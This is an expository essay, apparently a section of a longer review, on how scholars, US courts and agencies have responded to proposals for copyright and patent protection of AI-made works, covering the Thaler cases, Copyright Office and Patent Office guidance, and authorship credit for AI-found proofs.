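In 2021 Yanisky-Ravid and Regina Jin proposed a separate patent track for AI. The track covers inventions made by AI systems as well as AI technology, such as algorithms and trained models, according to Bhandari's summary in *Summoning a New Artificial Intelligence Patent Model* (2021), which reports the view that AI-made inventions "must be patentable". The Ono position paper describes the track in the same way. Patents on AI technology alone would be compatible with the 2018 article, but by including AI-made inventions Yanisky-Ravid reversed her position on that article's central question.

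In 2018 she and Liu denied that patents were the right incentive for such inventions, but the 2021 article argues that patents would reward labour, attract investors and make research more efficient. It also adopts a version of the reform that she and Liu had considered inferior. To decide whether an invention is obvious, examiners would imagine "a skilled person using an ordinary AI tool in the art". The coat hook would then count as obvious if any competent designer with ordinary software could have found the same shape.

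Bhandari lists three further rules. Patent offices would examine applications faster, use AI tools to do so, and grant patents for less than the usual twenty years. The article appeared during the Covid-19 pandemic and argues that a company might miss the peak in demand for a drug while waiting for a patent. The Ono position paper adds a requirement that applicants deposit their algorithms, because nobody can see how the system reached its result. One part of the 2018 argument survives: that ordinary patent law doesn't suit AI-made inventions.

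The Ono paper advises against abolishing patents for AI-made inventions. It proposes that Israeli law recognise an "augmented human", a professional who works by means of an AI system. This person would count as the inventor, and the patent would go to whoever contributed the main part of the invention. A human would always own the patent and bear the legal responsibility, and the application would disclose the system's role. The paper is undated but mentions a meeting held in September 2022. It names no authors and refers to Yanisky-Ravid in the third person, so its recommendations can't safely be attributed to her, although she taught at the college.

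The paper also finds the work-made-for-hire model hard to apply, because an AI system has no legal personality and no contract with its supposed employer. The paper's own solution assumes that there are always "people in the loop". If so, the law can look for the person who contributed most, an approach the 3A articles had called outdated.

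## How have other scholars, courts and agencies responded?

Later scholars have used Yanisky-Ravid's account of the technology more than her proposed remedies. Some agree that AI systems can create or invent without a human author or inventor, but propose different changes to the law. Others think existing law already handles such cases correctly. US courts and agencies still require authors and inventors to be human, so anything made entirely by a machine can't be copyrighted or patented.

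### What later writers took from the articles

Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, cites all three articles from 2017 and 2018 in *The Machine as Author* (2020), mostly for facts about AI. He takes the example of the painting robot e-David and a description of neural networks from *Generating Rembrandt*, and quotes the patent article on AI systems' ability to produce unpredictable results independently. He also disputes one of the articles' proposed remedies, the work-made-for-hire model. His argument doesn't depend on whether a "3A era" has begun, because he asks who made the choices in a particular work.

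He repeats the claim that the robot e-David "draws original paintings" from its photographs. The example is weak because Yanisky-Ravid classes e-David as "quasi-AI" later in her article.

Blaszczyk (2023) engages with less of her work in *Impossibility of Emergent Works' Protection in U.S. and EU Copyright Law*. He lists *Generating Rembrandt* among the writings contrary to his view that copyright requires a human author, and responds to her work-made-for-hire model in one paragraph.

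Writers who agree with Yanisky-Ravid's premise may have got it elsewhere. Gervais cites a 1969 article in which Karl Milde asked whether a computer could be an author or an inventor. The law professor Ryan Abbott argued in *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016), a year before *Generating Rembrandt*, that an invention need not come from a human to deserve a patent.

### Patents on what machines invent

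Abbott, of the University of Surrey, leads the Artificial Inventor Project, which brings test cases for output with no human creator. In written evidence to a US Senate subcommittee, Abbott (2023) asked Congress to make inventions with no human inventor patentable. Applications would name the AI system as the inventor, but the system's owner would own the patent, and the system would not become a legal person.

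Like Yanisky-Ravid, he considers the people involved with the system and finds that sometimes none of them qualifies as an inventor. A programmer who builds a general problem-solver has not conceived the particular solutions it later finds, just as an inventor's teachers and parents don't share in the patent. A user doesn't become an inventor merely by asking for an answer, since telling another person to solve a problem doesn't usually make someone an inventor. Someone who recognises the value of a result may qualify, as in Burk's example from cell biology, but only if recognising it takes skill.

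Abbott makes a weaker claim than the 3A articles do about how often an invention has no human inventor. He says that people are still very much involved most of the time and can qualify as inventors. His proposal covers the remaining cases and would be worth having even if they were rare.

Yanisky-Ravid and Liu's 2018 proposal would leave those cases without patents. Abbott, too, objects that someone has to pay for clinical trials and other costs that come after the invention. Yanisky-Ravid and Liu could reply that a patent is not the only way to pay for trials. When a new drug is approved, US law bars competitors from relying on the company's test data for several years, even if the company has no patent. This protects the spending on trials without anyone having to decide who invented the drug. The rule doesn't cover alloys or batteries that are expensive to develop, so Abbott's objection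 still applies outside medicine.

Abbott also wants the machine named as the inventor, for honesty's sake. Naming it would remove the incentive for false reporting that the Ono position paper describes, and the patent would still go to a person or firm. Abbott would give the patent to the system's owner, whereas Yanisky-Ravid would give copyright to the user, but he expects owners, users and programmers to rearrange ownership by contract.

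Dornis (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation*, shares the premise but proposes a weaker right. He calls the output of an autonomous system an "emergent invention", adapting a term from copyright scholarship. One of his examples is an antenna designed by a genetic algorithm to meet a target that people set.

According to Dornis, current US doctrine treats the first human who recognises such a result as its inventor. He finds this contradictory, because a patent system that is supposed to reward human ingenuity gives a full patent to an onlooker. He also thinks a full patent would give too much protection, because inventing will become cheaper. He favours something like the "petty patents" of other countries, with a narrower scope or a shorter term.

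Dornis's defence of having some right in machine-made inventions is a good answer to Yanisky-Ravid and Liu's alternatives to patents. He points out that smaller firms usually lack the resources to protect themselves by other means, such as trade secrecy, so the largest AI companies might gain most if there were no patents. He also doubts that the courts would help smaller firms. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from copying a rival's war reports, although no copyright protected them. Later courts have mostly confined that ruling to its facts, so a small firm whose machine-made invention was copied could not count on it.

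Yanisky-Ravid and Liu could point out that a weaker right has its own drawbacks. Patent offices would have to tell emergent inventions from human ones, and applicants would want to claim a human inventor to get the stronger right. If inventing became cheap, competitors would also have many small rights to search and avoid.

Dornis himself identifies a problem with the argument that patents spread knowledge. Industry made aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone described how it works in the body. An AI system may likewise find a drug without explaining why it works, and the drug's patent would disclose the formula but not the explanation. He fears that if later systems build on many such results, people will understand less and less of the technology they use.

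### Whose choices made the work?

Gervais accepts more of Yanisky-Ravid's factual case than many critics do. He agrees that computers are no longer simple tools or machines that carry out a programmer's plan. He writes that deep learning makes the output unpredictable and so breaks its causal link to the programmer and the user. But unlike Yanisky-Ravid, he concludes that once a system has crossed this "autonomy threshold", its output belongs to the public.

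Gervais reasons that originality consists of creative choices, and that under US law a human must make them. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. Gervais would have courts trace the choices in a disputed work in the same way and disregard those a machine made. If someone asks an image generator for a lighthouse in a storm, accepts its composition and then repaints the sky, they could have copyright in the new sky, but anyone could copy the lighthouse.

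Gervais's view conflicts with the objective test of Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez, which looks only at the finished work. He calls that kind of approach a "copyright Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. He cites an experiment by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in which adults told human from machine poetry 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. In Gervais's view, a poem that passes for human work does not show whether a human process produced it, and copyright exists to encourage the human process.

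Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez could answer that Gervais's test is hard to apply because the person claiming copyright usually holds the evidence of who chose what. Gervais argues that courts already separate protected from unprotected material in software disputes. But in those cases they can often compare a program with earlier ones, whereas a picture made partly by AI may not show which choices were the user's. Unless the user kept the intermediate versions, the court may have little evidence beyond the user's own account.

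Gervais also objects that Yanisky-Ravid's work-made-for-hire model reverses the purpose of the existing rule. That rule gives human creations, such as the work of a film's writers and director, to a legal person that may not be human, whereas she would use it to give a machine's creation to a human. She could reply that legal fictions are often extended beyond their original purpose, and she already concedes that hers needs a new statute. That is a fair answer on whether Congress could extend the rule, but it doesn't explain why Congress should.

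Gervais and Yanisky-Ravid are closer on responsibility. Gervais traces the link between owning a text and answering for it to the debates around Britain's first copyright statute, in 1710. Daniel Defoe thought it unreasonably severe to punish authors for their books while denying them the profits. Gervais concludes from this that nobody should have copyright in a work without also being liable if it libels someone or infringes their rights. He doubts that the programmers, owners and users of AI systems would accept liability for everything the systems produce.

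Yanisky-Ravid also links rights to responsibility, and would use copyright to make the user liable. Her model meets Gervais's condition, since the user who gets the right also gets the responsibility. He even says that if the law did recognise a human stand-in for the machine, it should probably be whoever operated it or asked it to produce the work. They still disagree about whether taking responsibility can replace making creative choices as the basis for copyright. Gervais has the better argument about the purpose of copyright, because a legislature can make users liable without giving them anything in return.

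### Without an author, is there a work?

Blaszczyk's argument would hold even if every factual claim in the 3A articles were true. Copyright protects the expression of ideas, and an expression needs someone who expresses it. On his account, a picture with no human author is therefore not a "work" in the legal sense. Like a fact or a landscape, it cannot be owned under copyright, although a person who adds enough of their own expression can make a protected work from it.

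He compares law to a game whose rules decide which acts count. Copyright law treats a beaver's dam as part of nature, however ingenious it is. Whether machines are "really" creative is therefore a question for philosophers or psychologists, and the answer would not change who can hold copyright. The same reasoning rules out the work-made-for-hire model under present law, because an employer can't take over a copyright that never existed.

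The word "impossibility" in his title is too strong if it means that no legislature could protect works with no human author. Yanisky-Ravid could cite Britain's 1988 Act, which does protect them, even if the rule fits awkwardly with the rest of copyright.

Blaszczyk also makes two arguments about legislation. The US Constitution lets Congress protect the "Writings" of "Authors", words that he says are usually read to exclude output with no human author. In the European Union, the Court of Justice requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and member states can't adopt a looser standard. If he is right, Yanisky-Ravid's proposed "tenth missing category" of works made for hire might need more than an ordinary US statute, and France or Germany could not adopt a similar rule alone. She could avoid the problem by proposing a separate right instead of copyright, as Dornis does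 for inventions.

### Copyright in the courts and at the Copyright Office

The main US case concerns a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register it, naming his "Creativity Machine" as the author and claiming the copyright as the machine's owner. He told the Copyright Office that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Office refused, and a federal district court upheld the refusal in August 2023. During the lawsuit, Thaler said that he had directed and controlled the system. Blaszczyk recounts that the court would not consider this claim because it contradicted what he had told the Office.

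In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also ruled against Thaler. It relied on the Copyright Act as a whole. The Act measures the usual term of copyright by the author's life, lets family members inherit certain rights and requires a signature to transfer ownership, none of which makes sense for a machine. Yanisky-Ravid had used some of the same facts to argue that an AI system should not own copyright, but the court used them to show that an AI system can't be an author either.

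Thaler also argued that the picture was a work made for hire, with the machine as his employee. Yanisky-Ravid's model is very similar, but she presents it as a proposal for new law. The court answered that every copyrightable work, including a work made for hire, needs a human author to begin with. Under the statute, the employer is "considered the author", which moves the copyright in a human's work to the employer but does not create copyright where no human was the author. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

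The decision supports one part of the 3A argument, that if a work has no human creator, it has no author under the existing rule. But the court relied on Thaler's own account that no human was involved and never examined how the picture was made, so the case is not evidence that machines create alone. The court also said that people can have copyright in works they make with AI, left any change of policy to Congress, and declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author.

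The Copyright Office has dealt with the more common case, in which a person contributes something. In 2023 it considered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova with images from the generator Midjourney. The Office protected her text and her arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images. One of its reasons was that Midjourney produces images "in an unpredictable way", so users don't control them enough to be their authors. Yanisky-Ravid had used much the same reasoning to conclude that unpredictable output lacks an author, but the Office concluded that nobody should own the images.

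The US Copyright Office's January 2025 report on copyrightability relied less on unpredictability. It discusses the painter Jackson Pollock, who couldn't foresee exactly where his paint would land but chose the colours, layers and movements. The deciding factor, according to the Office, is how much control a person has over the expression. It found that prompts alone did not give users enough control with the technology then generally available, even when they revised the prompts many times. People can still have copyright in their own material that remains visible in the output, in changes they make to the output, and in a creative selection or arrangement.

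The report agrees with Yanisky-Ravid that much AI output has no human author, but not that this calls for new legislation. It rejects a special right for such output because it found no convincing need for one.

### Patents in the courts and at the Patent Office

Thaler also lost his US patent case. He had applied for patents on a food container and an emergency light, naming his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, held that an inventor must be a human being because the Patent Act calls the inventor an "individual". The court did not decide what happens when a person invents with the help of AI.

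Abbott, who was Thaler's lead lawyer, thinks the court misread a sentence Congress added in 1952, saying that how an invention was made shall not count against its patentability. The court held that the sentence applies only to the obviousness test, where it appears. The court's reading seems more natural, but Abbott's policy point still holds, that an identical container can be patentable or not depending on who or what thought of it.

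Other countries have mostly reached the same result. The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office checks only whether an application meets formal requirements, so the grant is weak evidence that the law allows an AI inventor.

In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on inventions that people make with AI. Examiners had to decide whether a person had made a significant contribution, using a test designed for joint inventors. In November 2025, the office withdrew that guidance and told examiners to apply the ordinary test of whether a human conceived the invention. The new guidance treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases. This is close to the 1978 view of the computer as an "inert instrument", which *Generating Rembrandt* rejects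 for neural networks.

An invention that no human conceived cannot be patented, which is the result Yanisky-Ravid and Liu recommended in 2018. They argued that patents are the wrong incentive for machine-made inventions, whereas the court relied on the meaning of a word in the statute. The practical effect may be smaller than Yanisky-Ravid and Liu wanted, because the Patent Office generally presumes that an application names the right inventor. A company that credits one of its engineers will therefore often get its patent, though somebody could challenge it later.

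### Credit for mathematical proofs

Mathematicians now face a related dispute about credit. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Mathematicians who signed the Leiden Declaration want to reserve credit for humans.

A byline doesn't determine ownership. Copyright can protect a paper's wording but not its theorems, which anyone may use. If Claude wrote a paper with no human authorship, the text would have no US copyright under *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. A mathematician who signs a proof that a machine found doesn't become the author of its text under copyright law by signing it.

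OpenAI's practice looks like the work-made-for-hire model, in which the firm counts as the author and the AI system is not named. Anthropic's is closer to Abbott's proposal for patents, which would name the machine as inventor but give ownership to someone else. Current law allows both companies to sign papers as they do, but journals and universities can still decide which names to accept.
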